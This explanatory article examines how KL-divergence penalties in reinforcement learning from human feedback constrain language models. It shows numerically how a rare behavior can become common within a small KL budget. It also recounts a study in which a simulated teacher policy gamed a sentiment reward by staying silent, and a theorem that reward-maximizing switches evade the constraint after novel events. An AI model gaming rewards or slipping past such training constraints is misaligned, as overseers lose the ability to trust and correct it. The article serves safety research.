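# KL divergence as a token-level distance, and the large behavioral changes it can miss

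## What a KL budget measures and what it charges for a behavior

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Statisticians have used it since 1951. In language modeling, it is best known as a way to limit how much a model changes during training. Developers take a model that already writes competently, train it by reinforcement learning to earn a high score, and subtract from that score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. They hope that a model whose probabilities stay close to the original's will also behave like the original. How far that hope holds depends on what the divergence measures, and much of the answer follows from arithmetic alone.

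### The penalized objective

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The model in training is called the *policy* because it acts as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token or action. The *reference model* is a fixed model, nearly always a copy of the policy from the start of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the strong, general model from the previous training stage. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximizes. It may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, or from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. It is called a proxy because it only approximates what the designers want.

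Training then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward the policy loses for each nat of divergence. A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. Developers can fix β and accept whatever divergence results, or they can fix the divergence and let β adjust. In both cases the policy has a KL budget, which limits how much it can diverge.

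The penalty is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximizes its task reward while staying as close as possible to a prior policy, and used a trained sequence model as the prior. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human judgments. The penalty kept the output varied and kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks it also kept the text coherent, because the labelers judged only style and nothing else in the objective favored coherence. For those tasks the team set a target KL (6 nats for "vividly descriptive" continuations, 10 for "positive and happy" ones), and a controller adjusted β by at most 2% per update to reach it. For summaries they fixed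 β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

Keeping the reward model valid has become the main one of these purposes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty as mainly a way to limit the damage from reward model errors by keeping the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. This purpose concerns the policy's behavior, but the penalty is calculated only from probabilities.

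### From tokens to whole responses

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a complete response y to some prompt, and π₀(y) for the reference model's probability. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summing over every possible response y.

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response to which the reference assigns zero probability. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that the usual estimate from samples is so noisy that it is sometimes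 negative, even though the true value cannot be.

KL is not strictly a distance, because its value depends on the order of the two models. It averages over the policy's own responses, so it increases a lot when the policy often does something the reference rarely does, but comparatively little when the policy stops doing something the reference does.

Developers compute all this from tokens. A model's probability for a response is a product of its probabilities for each token given the text so far, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

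ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = Σ ln( π(token t | text so far) / π₀(token t | text so far) ), summing over the positions t.

With the earlier text fixed, the average log ratio over the policy's next token is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between whole responses is exactly the expected sum of these per-token divergences over responses sampled from the policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, treat this whole-response divergence as the intended objective of KL-regularized training and the token terms as the common way to estimate it.

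A KL divergence summed over tokens can be converted to an average per token if the response length is known. The sample code in Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, sums the token terms. The loss in *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training tool, divides them by the number of tokens. (GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.) Ziegler and colleagues used continuations of 24 tokens, so their 10-nat target was about 0.42 nats per token. The same 10 nats over a 500-token response is 0.02 nats per token, which looks like a far tighter constraint.

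The gap between average KL per token and total KL is larger for long reasoning traces. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* allows responses of up to 32,768 tokens. At that length, an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 33 nats.

### The least a behavior can cost

Any behavior that can be recognized from a response, such as apologizing, flattering the user, or calling a command that deletes files, divides all possible responses into those that show it and those that do not. Let q be the share of the reference model's responses that show the behavior, and p the policy's share. How much divergence does the move from q to p require?

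Consider a response that shows the behavior. Its probability under the policy is p times its probability among the policy's behavior-showing responses, and the reference model's probability splits the same way. The log ratio for that response is therefore ln(p/q) plus a second term, which compares how the two models distribute probability *within* the class. Responses without the behavior give ln((1−p)/(1−q)) plus a similar term. Averaging over the policy's responses gives an identity that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves for a model of training with "good" and "bad" answers:

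KL(π ‖ π₀) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) + p × (KL within the class) + (1−p) × (KL outside it).

The last two terms are themselves divergences, weighted by probabilities, so neither can be negative. Hence the cost of the move is at least

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

A policy has exactly this KL divergence if it multiplies the reference's probability of every response in the class by p/q, and of every other response by (1−p)/(1−q). Relative probabilities within each class stay the same, so both within-class terms are zero and only the term for the shift between classes remains. Such a policy produces only responses that the reference could also produce, but it produces some of them more often.

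Some prices, in nats for the whole response:

| Rate under the reference | Raise to 1% | Raise to 10% | Raise to 50% | Make certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

The right-hand column is ln(1/q). If the reference does something once in 1,000 responses, making it certain takes 6.9 nats, well under the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for 24 tokens of cheerful prose. Ten nats can raise a one-in-a-million behavior to about 76% of responses. The KL required grows only logarithmically with rarity, so a behavior a thousand times rarer needs just 6.9 more nats to become certain.

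Removing a behavior requires even less KL. When p = 0, the formula reduces to ln(1/(1−q)). If the reference does something in one response out of ten, such as asking a clarifying question, a policy can stop doing it with a KL of 0.11 nats. Removing a behavior that appears in half of all responses requires only 0.69 nats.

The formula depends only on how often the behavior occurs under the reference model and under the new model, not on what the behavior is. If the reference model opens one response in 1,000 with a line of verse and deletes a user's files in one response in 1,000, making either behavior occur in every response requires the same minimum KL divergence. To judge a real case, one has to know how likely the behavior was under the reference model, how many nats of KL divergence the change used, and what effect it had in the world. The first largely determines the second, but the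 third has to be assessed separately.

The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues are a fairly benign example. Before training, 10.4% of the model's summaries of news articles opened with the article's first three words; afterwards, 77.6% did. For Reddit posts, the figure rose from 1.3% to 28.3%. By the formula, those shifts require a KL divergence of at least 1.25 and 0.64 nats, respectively. (The rates are averages over many articles, but averaging can only lower the formula's result, so these are still valid minimums.) The model had become what the team called a "smart copier", and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries were copied whole from the source. The team's explanation, which fits the numbers well, is that the original model sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced the copying. Accuracy did rise, from 6 summaries in 30 to 29 in 30 on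 the news articles. But the labelers also preferred these extracts to summaries that people had written, and the team suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick substitute for judging quality.

Training usually uses more KL than the minimum a behavior requires. One reason is that the network may be unable to produce the ideal reweighting with any setting of its weights. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this point about such target distributions in general in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Another reason is that optimization is imperfect. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the best reward possible at each level of KL and found a significant gap, which longer training largely closed. The minimum is still the relevant number for safety because it determines how much behavior can change within a given budget.

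The same arithmetic shows that a KL penalty is good at discouraging gibberish. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token strings that a reward model scored highly, then asked how much KL divergence a chat model would incur by producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time. The chat model gave that string a log-probability of about −1,340. For a small share α of responses, the divergence is roughly α ln(α/q), which here comes to 13.35 nats, and the average reward would barely change. Fluent misconduct may require much less divergence, because q is then the total probability of all responses that show the behavior, which can be high even when each response is extremely improbable.

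### What the penalty buys at the optimum

So far p has been free to take any value. A penalized objective picks one. To find it, write the objective for a single prompt as Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where r(y) is the proxy reward, and require that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation in a few lines. Differentiating with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ for the constraint, yields

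r(y) − β( ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the total one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Without the penalty the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, a collapse that Korbak and colleagues regard as the main thing the KL term prevents. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading an error in the reward is false evidence, and the prior holds out against it only in proportion to the logarithm of how rare the rewarded thing was.

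Suppose that a behavior earns 1 point more than its absence and that nothing else affects the score. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(1/β), which is about 22,026 when β = 0.1. A behavior that appears in 1 of every 1,000 reference responses would appear in about 96% of the optimal policy's responses. Relative probabilities don't change among responses that have the behavior, or among those that lack it, so this is the minimum-KL reweighting described in the previous section. The KL divergence is about 6.4 nats, so the penalty is 0.64 points, while the behavior adds 0.96 points to the expected reward.

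An error in the reward can make the behavior take up half of all responses if it gives the behavior a reward advantage of roughly β ln(1/q). At β = 0.1, that is 0.69 points for a one-in-1,000 behavior and 1.38 points for a one-in-a-million behavior. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores had a variance of 1 over the reference model's outputs, so on that scale these advantages are about 0.7 and 1.4 standard deviations. A learned reward model would not have to be very wrong to produce errors of this size.

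The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. The original GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards across responses to the same prompt, so a β from one training setup does not carry over to another that scales rewards differently. With an unscaled reward of 0 or 1 and a β of 0.001, the optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of producing a response with reward 1 by exp(1000). A coefficient that small may stabilize training, but it puts almost no limit on how far the final policy can move from the reference model.

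### What a small divergence does guarantee

A KL budget limits how far the distribution of any measurable result can shift. Sorting responses into two classes gave a lower limit on the divergence, and the same argument works with any number of classes. It also works for any procedure that turns a response into a result, such as counting the words, running the code, or giving the text to a reader and recording what the reader does next. If we apply the same procedure to both models' responses, the KL divergence between the two distributions of results cannot exceed the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses. This is the data-processing inequality. It covers every statistic of the responses, including those nobody has thought to measure, and few other safeguards are that broad. For an agent that acts over many steps, the bound holds for the total divergence over the episode,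 but not for the divergence per action.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into percentage points. If p and q are the rates of some behavior under the two models, then

|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2).

With 0.02 nats for the whole response, the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality is √0.01, or 0.1, so no behavior's rate can change by more than 10 percentage points. This limit is nearly tight for common behaviors, since going from 50% to 60% requires 0.0201 nats. With 10 nats, the right-hand side is 2.2. Rates can never differ by more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality rules out nothing, and the exact formula rules out little except for behaviors that were very rare to begin with.

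Even the small budget of 0.02 nats can matter for those rare behaviors. Under the exact formula, it allows a one-in-1,000 behavior to rise to about 1.2%, which is far less than a 10-point increase but still a twelvefold one. Whether that is negligible depends on the behavior.

The inequality limits probabilities, but not the average of a quantity that can take enormous values. Kwa and colleagues use this gap to make a separate objection to KL penalties, which applies when a reward's errors have heavy tails.

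### How a reported figure can mislead

A total KL divergence of 0.02 nats over a response means that the probability of any behavior can change by at most 10 percentage points. An average of 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10 nats, which puts almost no limit on the change. A reader of a training log therefore has to know whether the chart shows the total or the per-token average.

The per-token average also doesn't show where in a response the divergence occurs. Suppose the first token of a 500-token response determines whether the model complies with a request or declines it, and training makes the model always choose an opening that the reference chose once in 1,000 times. If the probabilities of the tokens after that opening stay the same, the policy diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats at the first token and by zero at the other 499. The average is only 0.014 nats per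 token, even though the model now always responds in a way it almost never did before.

For models that respond to prompts, Amini and colleagues note that the reported KL is also averaged over a collection of prompts. If the same 6.9-nat change happens on one prompt in 100 and the policy matches the reference on the rest, the mean is 0.069 nats per response, or 0.00014 per token. The mean does not reflect the policy's behavior on prompts outside the collection. The χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, is far more sensitive to such concentrated changes.

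Developers can avoid the problems with both averages by logging the sum over tokens and examining the distribution over prompts instead of its mean. But KL still doesn't account for the consequences of a behavior. Even when measured over whole responses on the right prompts, it penalizes a line of verse and a deleted directory equally if the reference model produced them equally often and the trained model now does too. A developer who wants a larger penalty for the deletion has to add it elsewhere in the objective.

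The code may also fail to apply the penalty that its settings specify. The simplest estimate of KL is the log ratio of the sampled tokens' probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If the code subtracts this estimate from the reward, the training signal is correct on average. If it instead puts the estimate into the loss and differentiates it there, as some implementations do, the expected gradient is zero, because probabilities must sum to one and so the average change in their logarithms is zero. The β term then adds noise without restraining the policy. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with several variants and found that this "vanilla" variant gave the least reward per nat, whatever the value of β.

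Shah and colleagues ran similar comparisons on two other models. Putting the log ratio in the loss made training unstable at several settings of β. A second popular estimator, which is never negative and fluctuates less, made training collapse when they put it in the reward. Training was stable with this estimator in the loss, where GRPO puts it, but the gradient was biased and did not optimize the intended objective. Of the four combinations, only the log ratio in the reward had an unbiased gradient.

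### Which recipes still use the penalty

Many developers have stopped penalizing divergence from a reference model, at least in training on problems with checkable answers. Hugging Face's GRPO tool sets β to 0 by default. Its documentation cites several studies that found the KL term unnecessary and says that omitting it is now common practice. *F-GRPO* (2026) drops the term in its main experiments, following DAPO, an influential open recipe from 2025. In a side comparison that included a penalty, the best coefficient was 0.001. Lambert lists more cases from 2026. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In TMax, a recipe Lambert helped write for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted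 it.

His explanation is that a program that verifies answers is much harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model, so there is less for the penalty to protect against. Agents that take 20 or more turns have also drawn attention to a different concern, which is that the copy of the model that generates the training episodes can drift from the copy that learns from them. Newer methods limit that gap but not the distance from the starting model.

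Other work has kept the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the estimator so that its gradient is unbiased, and reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, with mathematics doing well under a weak penalty or none. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, compared a coefficient of 0.005 with zero on its 7-billion-parameter models. The variety of the policy's outputs fell sharply without the penalty, and offline test scores were a better guide to online task completion with it. That better guidance is useful, but it is different from preventing reward hacking, in which a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05, according to Lambert.

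Researchers can still measure the KL divergence after dropping the penalty. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β at zero, in which the logged KL rises and then fluctuates. He calls this shape healthy and says a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. However, Hugging Face's tool logs the KL only when β is above zero, so a run on its default settings, where β is zero, does not record how far the policy has moved.

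## A simulated teacher that learned to say nothing

The arithmetic of KL divergence shows how much more common a behavior could become within a given budget, but not that ordinary training will find it. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave a policy a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation and trained it to play a teacher whose student responds happily. The policy learned to stop talking. A theorem in the paper suggests that much stronger systems would have a similar problem, which the paper attributes mostly to the reference model rather than to KL.

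### The set-up

The base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant, plays both teacher and student in a written conversation. The student's lines come directly from Mixtral, with the randomness turned nearly off. The teacher's lines come from the policy, which starts with Mixtral's predictions and is then adjusted by reinforcement learning. Unadjusted Mixtral is the reference model. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small sentiment classifier scores that reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher receives the score as reward. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

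In ordinary conversation, a cheerful student is some evidence of a decent teacher. The team wanted a reward like the student's cheerfulness, which plausibly correlates with good outcomes in normal text but which nobody would want maximized.

They first tried a fixed KL coefficient but could not get it to work. Once the policy found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. So they built the KL budget into the network. At each token, the network outputs adjustments to Mixtral's scores for the possible next tokens, plus a number that sets what fraction of the remaining budget the next token may use. The software mixes the adjusted distribution with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gives the chosen divergence. After drawing a token, it subtracts that token's log probability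 ratio from the budget. Training raised the total budget slowly from zero so that the policy never explored without a constraint.

### What the policy did with its budget

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher says nothing. The student answers each empty line with another empty line, which the classifier scores at a neutral 0.5. An enthusiastic reply could score at most twice as much but would use many more tokens, so blank exchanges collect more total reward before the transcript is full. The 20-nat policy also switches from double to single line spacing, which makes room for more of them. A budget of 10 nats is too small for the policy to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still uses almost the whole budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

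Most of the divergence comes from the first few replies, because Mixtral, the reference model, rarely predicts that a teacher will ignore a student. But Mixtral also continues patterns, so after several blank exchanges it predicts another one, and the policy can remain silent with almost no further divergence. If Mixtral instead gave an empty reply a 5% chance at every turn, regardless of what came before, thirty empty turns would produce a divergence of 90 nats, far above either limit.

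Nobody measured how likely the silence was under the reference model, but the KL budget implies a minimum. If a policy always produces a behavior and stays within 20 nats of the reference model, the reference model must produce that behavior at least once in about 485 million episodes. For 10 nats, the minimum is once in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the 10-nat policy is probably more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training data, even though it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

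The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers behind it are rough. The figure of one in 22,026 applies only if nearly every episode shows the behavior. If only half of the 10-nat episodes did, the same budget would cover a behavior that occurs once in two billion reference episodes, and the behavior would have to be rarer than that in the training data for the comparison to hold. A count of silent teachers in a large sample of web dialogue would help settle this, but the paper does not include one.

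The real-world effect was small because the student was simulated. The team describes the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and says a real student would probably find the silence condescending.

### How much worse, and how sure

The team showed GPT-3.5-turbo pairs of transcripts and asked which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of pairs in which it chose the first-named teacher.

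| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The reported margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, which implies about 300 pairs per comparison. They account for the sampling of transcripts but not for differences between training runs, of which there were few. The team trained three policies with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Dropping it makes sense if the question is what a well-optimized policy does, but one run in four at the smaller budget did not find the strategy as well as the others. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge even in 2024, although this matters less than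 it would for a subtle difference, because anyone can see from the transcripts that the teacher has stopped replying.

The team then trained the policies further on episodes of 512 tokens without raising the total budget. This halved the average divergence per token, but the conversations did not become more like Mixtral's. Empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and more frequent under the 20-nat budget. A longer episode leaves more of the conversation after the switch, where silence adds little divergence. A policy with 20 nats over 512 tokens was also much more consistently silent than one with 10 nats over 256, although both had the same average per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence, which is the best supported of the paper's practical lessons.

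### The theorem on novel situations

The theory replaces Mixtral with an idealized predictor. Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s, predicts a sequence by weighing every computer program that could have generated it. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. As data arrive, weight shifts to the programs that predicted them well. The predictor in the theorem is given a long record of actions by trusted people, and its forecast of their next action serves as the reference model. The paper calls this a Bayesian imitator.

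Suppose that something now happens for the first time in the record, and call it E. Take any program in the mixture and write a modified copy. Until E has happened, the copy runs the original program. After E, it searches for the actions that earn the most reward and takes them. The copy is longer than the original by some number of bits, Δ. Those bits have to describe E, describe the reward function, give the search a number that fixes how high a value to aim for, and supply a fixed amount of code for the search itself. In the paper's notation,

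Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the reward to be maximized, v is the target value, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is the constant for the search code.

The copy's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions until E occurs, so no amount of data before then can change the ratio of their weights. Since every program in the mixture has such a copy, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to maximizing reward once E occurs.

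The rest is one line. For any sequence of later actions, the imitator's probability is at least 2^−Δ times the probability under the reward-maximizing policy. The log of the ratio between them therefore never exceeds Δ ln 2, and neither does its average:

KL(maximizing policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats.

(The published theorem divides by log 2 where this step multiplies, which gives a looser bound.) A policy can therefore get nearly the best possible reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on how long it takes to describe the switch, not on how many actions follow or whether the trusted people would ever have behaved that way. The policy can copy the imitator exactly, using none of its KL budget, until something simple and new occurs.

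More training data helps very little, because it can only make the simplest event that has not yet happened harder to describe. A second result in the paper shows that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event that the record reaches length T for the first time, which is easy to describe even for some enormous values of T, such as ten to the hundredth power.

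In practice, Δ would exceed 20 nats. The paper calls the constant d small, about the amount of code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But 20 nats is only 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and no usual programming language could express a search over policies in so little space. A compact program of 100 bytes would come to about 555 nats. The theorem therefore does not show that a 10-nat or 20-nat budget would fail against an ideal imitator, and the experiment's budgets are not instances of its bound. The theorem matters most for long deployments, because Δ is counted only once while the total allowed by a per-token budget keeps growing. An agent that produces a million tokens at an average of 0.001 nats per token accumulates 1,000 nats, enough for about 180 bytes of instructions.

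### What the experiment leaves unconfirmed

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the silent teacher does not illustrate their whole theorem. Their argument has four parts. An imitator has to leave some probability on actions that people would never take, because it lacks the information to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. Policies that earn nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. And an imitator is especially unlikely to rule out behavior with a short description, above all in novel situations. They say that the experiment shows every part except the third, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Silence is simple and probably optimal for this reward, but that is a coincidence rather than a result of optimal behavior being simple.

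They also concede that Mixtral is not explicitly a Bayesian reasoner, that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic as a machine learning algorithm, and that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. They defend the idealization by arguing that it describes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry people building more careful predictors.

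The experiment also did not vary how unusual the situation was. The policy switched at the start of an ordinary conversation, with no unprecedented event to prompt it, so the part of the theory about novelty remains untested. In addition, the trainable part of the policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. Such a network may learn a crude pattern such as "end the line" more easily than a warmer style of teaching, regardless of how far each diverges from the reference model. Both this explanation and the paper's predict a simple policy, and the seven runs cannot distinguish between them. The sharp fall in per-token KL divergence after the first few blank lines is better evidence for the paper's account, because it comes from Mixtral's own probabilities.

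### Is the divergence at fault, or the reference?

The paper's title gives the principle that KL regularization is supposed to implement. If the reference model were the trusted person, regularization would keep the policy from doing anything that person would never do, because the KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference. In practice the reference only imitates the person, and a policy that stays close to the imitation does not necessarily stay close to the person.

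KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. The paper's counterexample uses a single yes-or-no action. The trusted person never takes it, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is then zero and KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is 0.01 nats, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

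The direction of each divergence matters. Training an imitator on human text minimizes KL(trusted ‖ imitator), which barely penalizes the imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do. If it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000, its loss rises by only 0.001 nats, so training does little to correct the error. Reinforcement learning, which limits KL(policy ‖ imitator), then gives the policy a strong incentive to exploit the error. The policy can make that action certain with a divergence of 6.9 nats.

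The paper also considers total variation, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and finds that it works worse than KL with the same reference. Under a total-variation limit, any action whose probability rises above the reference's must maximize expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. This is because total variation counts a given amount of moved probability the same wherever it lands. With a limit of 0.1, a policy can take a tenth of its probability away from poorly rewarded actions and put all of it on the best-rewarded action, even if the trusted person would never take that action. The same move would make the KL divergence infinite. In a setting where misconduct earns the highest reward, misconduct is therefore the only behavior that becomes more likely under a total-variation limit.

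This result concerns where the added probability goes. Total variation can still offer protection, since a limit of one in a million over an agent's lifetime would keep any event's probability from rising by more than one in a million. But that limit would leave almost no room for useful training, so the comparison with KL is fair at the budgets developers actually want.

But the diagnosis covers only part of the problem. A perfect reference would rule out what the trusted person never does, but a policy could still make the person's rare mistakes common with only a modest increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues assume that the trusted policy will reliably avoid the particular outcomes in question, and they promise a solution only for behavior that the demonstrators never attempt. A better imitator does not help with ordinary misconduct, because people sometimes commit it.

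### An imitator that asks for help

For behavior that the trusted person never shows, the paper proposes a different reference model, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Like a Bayesian imitator, it keeps a weighted collection of hypotheses about the person it imitates, called the demonstrator. A Bayesian imitator averages the hypotheses' predictions, but this one gives each action the lowest probability that any serious hypothesis assigns to it. A hypothesis counts as serious if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as likely. These minimums can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

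Suppose two hypotheses about the teacher are still plausible. One assigns a 99% probability to encouragement and 1% to silence, and the other assigns 100% to encouragement. The averaging imitator leaves some probability on silence. The pessimistic imitator assigns 99% to encouragement and zero to silence, and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time.

This restores the guarantee by a short argument. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the serious hypotheses, the minimum can never be higher than the demonstrator's own probability. Lower probabilities in the reference make every log ratio larger, so

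KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator).

Any policy within the KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the demonstrator. The imitator assigns zero probability to anything the demonstrator never does, so a policy that might do it has infinite KL divergence from the imitator. The true description of the demonstrator stays among the serious hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times its initial weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a similar result and uses it to bound the probability that an agent's action does harm. According to the paper, the averaging imitator rules out only what a person is known never to do, while the pessimistic one also rules out what a person *might* never do.

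A policy that stays close to such a reference must also be able to stop and ask. If the serious hypotheses disagree completely, the reference assigns every action probability zero, and every policy that acts has infinite divergence from it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so requests become rarer.

The method works on a small scale in the paper's toy example, where a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients and the imitator considers about half a million descriptions of how she chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client ever left. The formal guarantee is far weaker than this performance. With equal starting weights on all the descriptions and the α used in the example, the proven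 limit on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10^50.

Nobody can yet build the imitator for language. Its hypotheses must include the true one, and no program exactly describes a human being. It needs a good value of α, which depends on the starting weight of that unknown true hypothesis, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can offer no general guidance on estimating it. It also has to track many hypotheses at once, while ordinary training produces a single network. An ensemble of networks is the obvious substitute, and Cohen and colleagues consider it a possible step. But they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If all the networks learned from the same text, they may all assign the same spare probability to a silent teacher.

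The imitator is less likely to finish a longer reply without asking for help. If the serious hypotheses leave a 1% probability of asking at each token, it finishes a 500-token reply unaided 0.7% of the time.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) encountered the same obstacle with a different method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their method also relies only on what several models agree on, but it selects outputs rather than serving as a reference model for training, and it can be built today. It draws a candidate output from one of several models, picked at random, and computes the probability that each model gives it. It then accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the lowest few values divided by the average of all of them. If only one rogue model gives the candidate a high probability, the method nearly always rejects it. After a set number of failed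 tries, it abstains. For any definition of "unsafe," the chance of an unsafe output is at most that number times the average risk of the safest few models.

In a test with 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images, the method never returned a tampered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one try and on none when allowed four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, and the tampering source was deliberately easy to catch. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with output length, which would make the method less useful for free-form text. They expect more overlap where answers are tightly constrained, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

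Pessimism can also go into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it stops overrating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained under a KL penalty did much better than unpenalized ones with the original reward model, but worse with the pessimistic one. This method is more practical than an intractable imitator, and it addresses the other cause of the silent teacher, a classifier that gave an empty string half the maximum score. But it doesn't bound how far the policy can move, so it relies on the reward model being pessimistic about the right responses.

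### Replies and later work

A peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), appeared at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence in July 2025. Its abstract still says that present systems are too weak to show the theorized failure precisely. It also still describes all leading language models as KL-regularized to a purely predictive model, but many recipes now omit the penalty or start reinforcement learning from a model that has already had some assistant training. No one seems to have independently replicated the teacher experiment.

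The most direct objection is about usefulness. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if we can judge a new situation from past rewards, we can probably also tell from past behavior what would be normal there. The first reader disagreed, because one can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognizing the steps that led to it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concedes much of this and predicts that the pessimistic reference will allow "decently-superhuman" performance but no more. The discussion did not settle how often a policy would have to stop and ask when the task itself is new, which may decide whether anyone would use the method.

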